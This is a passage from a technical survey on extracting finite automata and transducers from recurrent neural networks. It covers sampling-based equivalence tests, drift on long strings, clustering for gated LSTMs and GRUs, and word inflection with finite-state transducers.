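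Marzouk and de la Higuera show that the comparison is EXP-hard even when limited to strings up to a given length. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that can be solved in exponential time. They also show that if the weights the network assigns to strings form a probability distribution, an algorithm can decide whether any string's weight differs from the automaton's by more than c. The algorithm lists strings until they account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in both the network and the automaton. Each remaining string then has a weight of at most c in both, so its two weights can't differ by more than c.

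These proofs don't cover most of the networks discussed so far, which use sigmoid units and give accept or reject answers. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence is undecidable for sigmoid networks. They also leave open whether one can decide if a DFA accepts exactly the strings whose weight is above some threshold, which is closer to the question that extraction raises.

A finite test would be possible if one could bound the number of Nerode classes in the network's language. Under Casey's noise condition, a network with two hidden units and ε = 0.1 has at most 45 classes. If it agreed with a four-state DFA on all strings of up to 45 + 4 − 2 = 47 symbols, it would agree on every string. The test would require proving that the network tolerates the noise and then checking about 2.8 × 10^14 strings.

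With a tighter limit, far fewer strings are enough. Suppose we know that a network has at most four classes and want to compare it with the DFA for "no 000". The nine strings ε (the empty string), 0, 1, 00, 01, 000, 001, 0000 and 0001 reach every state and use every transition. The continuations ε, 0 and 00 tell any two states apart. Adding each continuation to each of the nine strings gives 19 different strings. If the network agrees with the DFA on all of them, it has at least four classes, hence exactly four, and its moves between them match the DFA's. Running 19 strings is quick, but nobody knows how to obtain such a limit for an ordinary trained network.

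*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) calls comparing an extracted automaton with its network generally intractable. Weiss and colleagues avoid this by comparing their proposed DFA with a partition of the network's state space. Most other researchers run the automaton and the network on a set of test strings, and *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Confidence Oracles* (2023) notes that this gives few provable guarantees about the automaton's accuracy or size.

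### What a random sample can show

If an automaton and a network disagree on a fraction p of the strings from some distribution, the probability that n independent random strings from it show no disagreement is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% when p is above about 3/n. So if 100,000 random strings show no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below about 0.003% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million strings without a disagreement.

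The calculation assumes that the automaton was chosen before the sample was drawn. If one extracts an automaton for each K from 3 to 15 and keeps one that passes, there are 13 chances for a bad automaton to get through. The limit for 100,000 strings then rises to ln(13/0.05)/100,000, or about 0.006%.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that supplied the strings. One of Watrous and Kuhn's networks for "no 000" wrongly accepted 000 and 1000. It made no other wrong decisions on strings of up to 15 symbols, though it was undecided on one. A sample of strings with exactly 100 symbols could never include either error. There are 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, and 100,000 random draws from them would miss both errors about 5% of the time. Testing every one would take fewer runs and find both.

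If a language contains almost all strings or almost none, a useless automaton can have high accuracy on short strings as well as long ones. An automaton that rejects everything is right on 99.5% of the strings up to length ten for language 1 and 99.7% for language 2. Measuring accuracy separately for strings in the language and strings outside it reveals the failure, since this automaton gets 0% of the strings in the language right and 100% of the others.

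*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) defines correctness by inclusion, which is useful when only wrongly accepted strings matter. For example, the automaton that rejects every string containing 00 passes a test of inclusion in the "no 000" language because it never accepts a string outside that language, although it rejects many strings that it should accept.

Weiss and colleagues found that, in practice, random sampling could miss differences between a DFA and the network. They ran L* on networks trained on balanced brackets and searched for counterexamples to each proposed DFA with both their partition and a random sampler that tried up to 1000 strings of each length. For one gated network, they quickly found short counterexamples with the partition but no comparable ones with the random sampler.

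Random testing can miss errors in an extracted automaton. For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of length 20 made up of "(" and ")", of which 16,796 are balanced. Only one balanced string is nested ten deep, with ten opening brackets followed by ten closing ones. An automaton that counts correctly up to depth nine and rejects anything deeper gets only that one string of length 20 wrong. A test of a thousand random strings of this length would find the error about one time in a thousand. Someone who suspects that the automaton can count only to a limited depth would try the nested string first.

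### Drift on long strings

An extracted automaton that agrees with the network on short strings often disagrees with it on long ones, because the network's behaviour changes with length. For example, Zeng and colleagues found merging clusters in 14 of 15 networks, not counting those for the vending machine. When they tested their "no 000" network on strings of up to 50 symbols, its hidden states moved away from the clusters along curves and gathered in the middle of the space. They attribute the points in the middle to steps after the fifteenth, beyond the length of the training strings, where the network could no longer make clear decisions. They also report that the share of correctly classified strings dropped substantially with length.

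A single hidden unit is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the unit has to remember for the rest of the string whether to accept. It starts at 0.95 for "accept" or 0.05 for "reject", and each further symbol changes its value from x to g(3.8x − 2), where g is the sigmoid. Starting from 0.95, it takes these values:

| Further symbols | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
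| Value of the unit | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit is right for nine symbols and wrong from the tenth on. A value that starts at 0.05 rises and also ends near 0.29, so the original difference eventually disappears. Training on strings with at most nine further symbols would not reveal this drift. The earlier unit with the update g(20x − 10) doesn't drift, because its larger weight creates two stable values, one near 0 and one near 1.

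Suppose the grid search at q = 2 is applied to the drifting unit, starting from 0.95 and from 0.05. One symbol takes 0.95 to 0.83, which is in the same cell, so that cell loops to itself. The cell containing 0.05 also loops to itself. The resulting automaton keeps the answer indefinitely and is right on strings of every length, while the network wrongly rejects all long strings that it should accept.

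The search succeeds because it tries only one step from each representative, so it never follows the drift. Counting transitions on short strings would also give the loops, since nine of the ten steps in the table stay in the upper cell. If the sample included many long strings, the cells would no longer correspond to the original answers. Extracting from short strings therefore tends to give a more accurate automaton that agrees less with the network on long strings.

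### Automata that outperform their networks

Wang and colleagues measured this effect while their second-order networks were still training. At several points they extracted an automaton, then tested the networks on short strings and on 100,000 random strings of 200 symbols. Their table is headed "classification errors", but the numbers must be accuracies. If they were errors, the network for language 1 would start with no mistakes on its training strings and misclassify all of them after 120 passes. Wang and colleagues also write that the networks reached 100% accuracy at points where the table has 1.0. The journal version has the same heading and numbers.

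The network for language 6 scores 0.0 early in training, which is puzzling because always giving the same answer would score higher. The early network scores may be based on a stricter criterion than the threshold of 0.5.

The next table shows the first point at which each automaton scored 100%, with the network's accuracy at that point:

| Language | Training passes | Network, short strings | Network, long strings |
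|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 98% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 300 | 91% | 2% |
| 3 | 10 | 99% | 9% |
| 4 | 40 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 800 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 210 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 60 | 99% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that extracting a correct DFA from an imperfect network can take less effort than training a perfect one. For language 3, they found the correct DFA after ten passes, while the network took forty to become perfect on the short test strings. For languages 5 and 6, extraction succeeded only once the network stopped making mistakes. They explain that changing any single symbol in an accepted string of language 5 makes it a rejected one, so the network needs much more training to separate its states.

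However, the 100% scores are weaker evidence than they look. A random string of 200 symbols belongs to language 5 half of the time and to language 6 about a third of the time, but almost never to any of the other five. For those five, an automaton that rejects everything would also score almost 100%. Wang and colleagues describe the early automaton for language 3 as correct, but for languages 1, 2, 4 and 7, the score alone can't distinguish the correct DFA from one that rejects everything.

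Wang and colleagues also studied automata they knew to be wrong. Two networks with nine hidden units, one each for languages 3 and 4, classified all the short test strings correctly, but the DFAs extracted from them were only 93% and 98% accurate on those strings. Because the networks made no mistakes there, these are also the rates at which the DFAs agreed with their networks. The researchers then tested the networks and the DFAs on 100,000 strings at each of several lengths from 20 to 200. As the strings grew longer, the networks made more mistakes and the DFAs made fewer, so the wrong DFAs were more accurate than their networks on long strings.

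Wang and colleagues explain that longer samples contain a larger share of strings that should be rejected. The networks wrongly accept some of these, while the DFAs, whose languages are close to the target, reject most of them. The "no 000" automaton that rejects every string containing 00 did better on long strings for the same reason. A wrong DFA can therefore score better on longer strings only because the test no longer includes the strings it gets wrong. Showing that a DFA matches the language better than the network would require a test with as many long strings in the language as outside it.

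An automaton can match the language better than the network does and still describe the network very poorly. For language 3 after ten passes, the automaton was right on all the long strings (200 symbols) and the network on only 9%, so the two disagreed on 91% of them. On short strings, the same automaton would predict the network's answers correctly about 99% of the time. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the length of the test strings is also given.

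A network's own accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the accuracy of its automaton. Dave and colleagues trained 3,600 networks, using ten random seeds per setting, and extracted 18,000 automata by clustering. Gated networks were best at classifying Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets, but the automata extracted from second-order networks were more accurate. Their accuracy also varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3 percentage points. For other types of network, the deviation was often 5 to 15 points with clustering and 16 to 22 with L*. Extracting from only the most accurate network can therefore give a worse automaton than extracting from several networks and comparing the results.

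Reported scores also need checking against their definitions. Slimi and colleagues' published formula for fidelity adds up the differences between the network's answers and the automaton's, so a perfect automaton would score 0. Their tables give 100 for automata without errors, so the numbers must be percentages of agreement.

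## Do these methods work on gated networks and real data?

Most of the networks discussed so far had a single hidden vector and read strings of 0s and 1s. Networks for speech and text usually have gates. Their inputs have thousands of different symbols, and there is no known automaton to compare the extracted ones against. Clustering still gives usable automata in some of these cases, but it needs many more clusters, and the automata are often much less accurate.

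### What gates change

A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step and multiplies into another vector. A GRU has two gates. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has three, and also a second memory vector, the cell vector c:

$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot \tilde c_t,\qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell vector remains, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate c̃ enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell vector appears in the hidden vector h.

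An LSTM's next step depends on both h and c, so h alone is not its full state. Suppose one unit's cell value is 2 after one string and −2 after another, and the output gate is at 0.01. The hidden values are then about 0.01 and −0.01, and clustering h is likely to put them together. If the next symbol opens the output gate and leaves the cell value unchanged, they become about 0.95 and −0.95. Separating such states requires clustering c along with h, which doubles the number of values per vector.

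Cell values also have no upper limit. With the forget and input gates near 1, a cell value can grow by almost 1 at every symbol, so an LSTM can use it as a counter. Counts of 5 and 50 add 2025 to the squared distance between two vectors, while a unit that switches from −1 to 1 adds only 4. K-means would then group vectors mostly by count, even if the count has no effect on the answer. If the answer does depend on the exact count, however large, the language isn't regular. Dave and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that LSTMs can simulate such counters, while GRUs and simple recurrent networks are limited to regular languages.

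A GRU has no cell vector, but its hidden state can still move slowly between clusters. Each new hidden value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate, and the update gate sets the candidate's weight. If the gate stays at 0.1 and the candidate at 1, a unit that starts at 0 takes the values 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27 over the first three symbols and passes 0.5 only at the seventh. The recorded vectors then form a trail between two clusters instead of two separate groups.

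### Gated and ungated networks on the Tomita languages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared Elman networks (the simple first-order kind), second-order networks, multiplicative integration networks, LSTMs and GRUs. They chose hidden sizes that gave each type about the same number of weights. For each type and language, they trained ten networks to 100% accuracy on the training strings. As in their earlier study, they then extracted 130 automata per type and language, with K from 3 to 15.

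On languages 2 and 4, the average accuracy of the automata approached or reached 100% for every type of network as K grew. On language 5, this happened only for second-order networks, and the automata from Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs were much less accurate than the rest. Wang and colleagues also counted how many of the 130 automata were perfect on the test strings. For languages 5 and 6, only second-order and multiplicative integration networks produced any perfect automata. On the easier languages other than language 1, the share of perfect automata rarely exceeded 50%. The automata from Elman networks on language 2 averaged almost 100% accuracy, but only about 10% were perfect.

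To explain why some languages are harder, Wang and colleagues define an entropy for a language. If r is the share of strings of length N that belong to it, the entropy is

$$H = 1 + \limsup_{N\to\infty} \frac{\log_2\big(r(1-r)\big)}{N}.$$

The entropy is 0 for languages 1, 2 and 7, about 0.88 for "no 000", and 1 for languages 5 and 6. Except for second-order and multiplicative integration networks, the average accuracy of the automata fell as entropy rose. But entropy only measures how evenly a language divides strings into accepted and rejected. The language of all strings that start with a 1 also has an entropy of 1, though a network only has to remember one symbol to recognize it.

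An Elman network has to spread at least one state of language 5 over several clusters, because each unit's input is the sum of a term from the hidden state, a term from the symbol and a constant. The language has four states, EE, OE, EO and OO, named for whether the numbers of 0s and 1s are even or odd. Reading a 0 from EE or a 1 from OO leads to OE, while reading a 1 from EE or a 0 from OO leads to EO. Both pairs of steps use the same two hidden states and the same two symbols, so a unit's two inputs add up to the same total in each pair. No unit can therefore be more active after both steps into OE than after both steps into EO, so OE and EO can't be two separate tight clusters. A second-order network has a separate weight matrix for each symbol, so it can use one cluster per state.

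This does not explain the poor results for LSTMs and GRUs, whose gates multiply state and input. Wang and colleagues call those results surprising. They suggest that distance may not separate the hidden states of these networks, and that the gates may act as decoders that can still distinguish them. They did not test this. The gated networks reached full training accuracy much faster than the others, so their hidden states may have had less training time to separate. Fifteen clusters may also have been too few.

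### How many clusters does a gated network need?

*Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, by Hou and Zhou, offers some evidence on this. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple networks and minimal gated units (MGUs), which have a single gate. Each network had three layers of ten units. One task was to recognize the string 0110 among the 16 binary strings of length four, and the other was the "no 000" language on strings of 5 to 20 symbols. For each of five networks per type, Hou and Zhou raised K until the automaton reached a target accuracy, which was 100% for the first task and only 70% for the second. The table gives the median K, with the range in brackets:

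| Network | Gates | "0110", 100% accuracy | "no 000", 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | 9 (5–22) | 41 (28–180) |
| MGU | 1 | 6 (5–8) | 8 (6–38) |
| GRU | 2 | 8 (7–25) | over 200 (85 to over 200) |
| LSTM | 3 | 13 (9–22) | 22 (19–72) |

The target of 70% is low. If the strings were uniformly random and all lengths equally likely, an automaton that rejects everything would score 57%. The language needs only four states, but three of the five GRUs did not give a 70% accurate automaton with any K up to 200. None of the LSTMs reached 70% with fewer than 19 clusters, which suggests that the limit of 15 in the comparison by Wang and colleagues was too low for gated networks.

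Hou and Zhou conclude that a recurrent network should have gates, but as few as possible. Although the MGU did best on both tasks, the order of the other types changed between tasks, and five networks per type is a small sample. The clusters may also have left out part of the state, since they describe the hidden vectors as having ten dimensions, while a three-layer network carries 30 values from step to step and a three-layer LSTM carries 60.

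A second clustering method appends a position feature to each hidden vector. For the j-th symbol of the i-th string, this feature is a list of zeros with j in the i-th place. It is meant to make vectors from the same string and nearby positions more similar. On "no 000", the method lowered the average K for simple networks from 72 to 56. But on "0110" it raised the average K for GRUs and LSTMs, and one network of each type never gave a correct automaton.

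A state should group strings that have the same future, but the position feature can separate them. The strings 0110 and 0111 produce the same hidden vector after 011, yet the position feature puts the two copies at a squared distance of 3² + 3² = 18. The largest possible squared distance between two hidden vectors of ten units with values between −1 and 1 is 40. K-means can therefore put copies of the same hidden vector in different clusters just because they come from different strings.

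### Stability across random seeds

Dave and colleagues trained 3,600 networks of four types (LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and multiplicative integration networks) on the seven Tomita languages and four Dyck languages with 2, 3, 6 and 8 kinds of brackets. They trained 200 networks per language, using five hidden sizes and ten seeds for each type, plus a second, partly trained set of 200 for each Tomita language. Parts of the paper give the total as 3,200, which would be the count with two Dyck languages instead of four. In addition to the automata from clustering, they extracted one automaton from each network with L\*, the query method.

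The hidden sizes were small, from one to five units per state of the smallest DFA on the Tomita languages. Training strings had 2 to 50 symbols, and a separate test used strings of 51 to 100. The table shows how the combinations compared:

| Networks | Clustering | L\* |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita, fully trained | similar accuracy to L\*, with far fewer states on language 5 | similar accuracy to clustering |
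| Tomita, stopped at about 85% accuracy | fairly stable, most of all for second-order networks | no valid DFA for LSTMs and GRUs on languages 3 and 7 |
| Dyck, second-order | stable | stable |
| Dyck, GRU and multiplicative integration | less stable | least stable |
| Dyck, LSTM and GRU | better than L\* | sometimes below the 50% expected from guessing |

Dave and colleagues observe that L\* depends heavily on its first counterexamples, especially for the Dyck languages. Since these languages aren't regular, even the stable automata can be correct only up to some nesting depth.

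Dave and colleagues' results for multiplicative integration networks seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who ranked these networks second only to second-order networks. Dave and colleagues found that the networks' accuracy on language 6 varied by 26 points across seeds, compared with 24 for GRUs, 16 for LSTMs and 0 for second-order networks. But Wang and colleagues extracted only from networks that had fitted their training strings perfectly. Dave and colleagues included networks that had failed to learn, so their figures reflect the difficulty of training as well as extraction. Second-order networks performed best in both studies.

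LSTMs can also drift on very long inputs. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* trained networks on strings of under 100 symbols and tested them on strings of a million. On language 3, the LSTMs began to make mistakes after about 300,000 symbols. On the language of strings that start with b and end with a, which requires remembering the first symbol, the LSTMs failed much earlier. Simple networks trained with noise made no mistakes at any length tested.

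### Words as symbols

Schellhammer and colleagues did early work on extracting automata from networks trained on natural language. They reduced the words in school-reader sentences to ten categories, leaving only 62 distinct sequences, 43 of which occurred once. The small alphabet kept the transition table manageable but removed most of what makes natural language difficult.

Hou and Zhou kept the words. They trained their four types of network on 2,000 film reviews, with a 300-number vector for each word, to decide whether a review was positive. They then extracted automata from the hidden states on 200 test reviews. Of all K from 2 to 20, the smaller values did better, so they reported K = 2. The table shows their results with the position feature, averaged over five networks except in the last column, where the five automata vote:

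| Network | Network's accuracy | Automaton's accuracy | Agreement with network | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 65% | 59% | 72% | 62% |
| MGU | 82% | 74% | 78% | 85% |
| GRU | 81% | 70% | 75% | 78% |
| LSTM | 72% | 67% | 75% | 76% |

With two states, a word can do only four things: leave the state unchanged, send both states to "positive", send both to "negative", or swap them. The automaton therefore can't weigh praise against criticism. Its answer depends on the last word that sends both states to the same one, and on any swaps after it. The transition table still makes some sense to a reader, since in two of the MGU automata the words that lead from the other state to the accepting one include "wonderful" and "spectacular", though they also include "painful" and "corruption".

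These accuracies are probably too high. Hou and Zhou tested the automata on the same 200 reviews they extracted them from, so that every word would have a transition. If a word occurs in only one review, its transition comes from the network's behaviour on that review, and the automaton then uses it to classify the same review. The vote's 85% is also only about six reviews above the MGU's 82%.

### Extracting rules that rewrite strings

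The most thorough test on natural data comes from Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*. A transducer is an automaton that also writes output at each transition, so it can turn "run" with the tags for third person, singular and present into "runs". Engineers use transducers on phones and in embedded systems because they need few resources, but building one by hand for basic word inflection can take an expert about forty hours. Ginn and colleagues wanted accurate transducers, not explanations of a network, so they also changed the network to make extraction easier. Their method has five steps:

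1. Align the letters of each input with the letters of its output. If an output letter has no partner, join it to a neighbour, so that every step reads exactly one input symbol.
2. Train a one-layer simple recurrent network to predict the next piece of output.
3. Run it on the training strings and on synthetic ones, and record the hidden states.
4. Cluster the hidden states with k-means, using at least 50 clusters.
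5. Read off the transitions, split clusters with conflicts, and minimize the result.

In the second step, the network predicts the output y from its hidden state and the next input symbol:

$$p(y_{t+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_y\,[h_t;\,x_{t+1}]\big).$$

The brackets join the two vectors, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. A transducer's output likewise depends on its current state and the next symbol. A penalty on how far the weights can stretch distances encourages the network to settle into discrete states. Ginn and colleagues avoided gated networks because they thought the memory cells retain information about all earlier states, so that the next hidden state depends on more than the current one. This is true of an LSTM if one looks only at the hidden state h, but not of a GRU, whose next hidden state depends only on the current one and the input.

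They also tried the density-based algorithms OPTICS and DBSCAN, but found no clear gain over k-means. The method resolves conflicts using a threshold that they tuned. Suppose the threshold is 3 and, on the letter "a", a cluster outputs "a" and moves to cluster 5 in 40 recorded steps, outputs "e" and moves to cluster 7 in 12, and moves to cluster 9 in one. The first two transitions are frequent, so a classifier (a support vector machine or logistic regression) splits the cluster to separate them, as in the refinement method of Weiss and colleagues. The method discards the third as noise. Since a split can create new conflicts in clusters that lead to the divided one, the method rechecks those clusters.

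Ginn and colleagues compared their transducers with two versions of OSTIA, an algorithm that merges the states of a prefix tree as long as no training pair contradicts the merge. For inflection, they also had transducers that linguistics students had written by hand. The table gives the share of test words with exactly the right output, averaged over the datasets:

| Task | Datasets | OSTIA | Data-driven OSTIA | Ginn and colleagues | By hand |
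|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word inflection | 22 | 16% | 17% | 76% | 90% |
| Spelling to sound | 15 | 6% | 9% | 33% | – |
| Historical to modern spelling | 7 | 44% | 43% | 51% | – |

On inflection, the extracted transducers beat both versions of OSTIA in every language except Swahili. They scored within five points of the handwritten transducers in nine languages and equalled them in Cebuano and Tajik, although the Tajik test has only 16 words. In other languages they scored far lower, with 44% against 93% for Ingrian and 53% against 100% for Swahili. On historical spelling, where leaving every word unchanged scores 37% on average, OSTIA beat the extracted transducers for German, Portuguese and Icelandic.

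OSTIA can merge two unrelated states if no training pair distinguishes them. The network's hidden states add evidence about which states are similar. However, Ginn and colleagues do not report the networks' accuracy, so it is unclear how many errors came from the networks and how many from extraction.

### What mattered, and what it cost

Ginn and colleagues removed each step in turn on four datasets to find out which ones mattered. The synthetic strings in the third step fill in transitions that the training words never use. For inflection, the method makes these strings by combining known words with other tags. For the other tasks, it generates strings of up to six letters from common letter sequences. Removing the synthetic strings lowered accuracy by 2 points for Zapotec inflection, 3 for Kongo inflection and 8 for Georgian spelling-to-sound conversion, but raised it by about 1 point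 for Swedish historical spelling.

Replacing the alignment method with a simple edit-distance alignment lowered the score by 19 points for Georgian, where letters and sounds use different symbols, but made little difference for the other languages. Networks trained to classify pairs as correct or incorrect and networks trained to predict the next pair of input and output gave transducers of similar accuracy, and neither was consistently better. Ginn and colleagues had expected the training task to matter a great deal.

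The extracted transducers are much larger than handwritten ones. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer has 280 states and the handwritten one has 30, and both are 86.5% accurate. Some of the extra states probably come from gaps in the data. Minimization can't merge two copies of a state if one has a transition on "k" and the other lacks it because the data had no example. The large number of clusters also leaves more copies to merge. An expert could still correct an extracted transducer by hand, and Ginn and colleagues suggest this would take much less work than writing one, though 280 states are harder to read than 30.

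Spelling to sound was the weakest task, mainly because a letter's sound often depends on letters that come later. For example, c stands for a k sound in "cat" and an s sound in "cent". The network reads from left to right and has to output a sound on reading c, when its hidden state and input are the same for both words. More clusters or more splitting would not help, because no choice of cells can separate two identical vectors. Inflection mostly avoids this problem because the tags come before the word.

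Ginn and colleagues propose two remedies but have not yet tried them. One is an alignment that delays the output, so that the transducer writes nothing on *c*, moves to a state that records the pending *c*, and writes the sounds for both letters once it has read *a* or *e*. The other is a network that reads in both directions. One would extract an automaton for each direction and convert the two into a single transducer.
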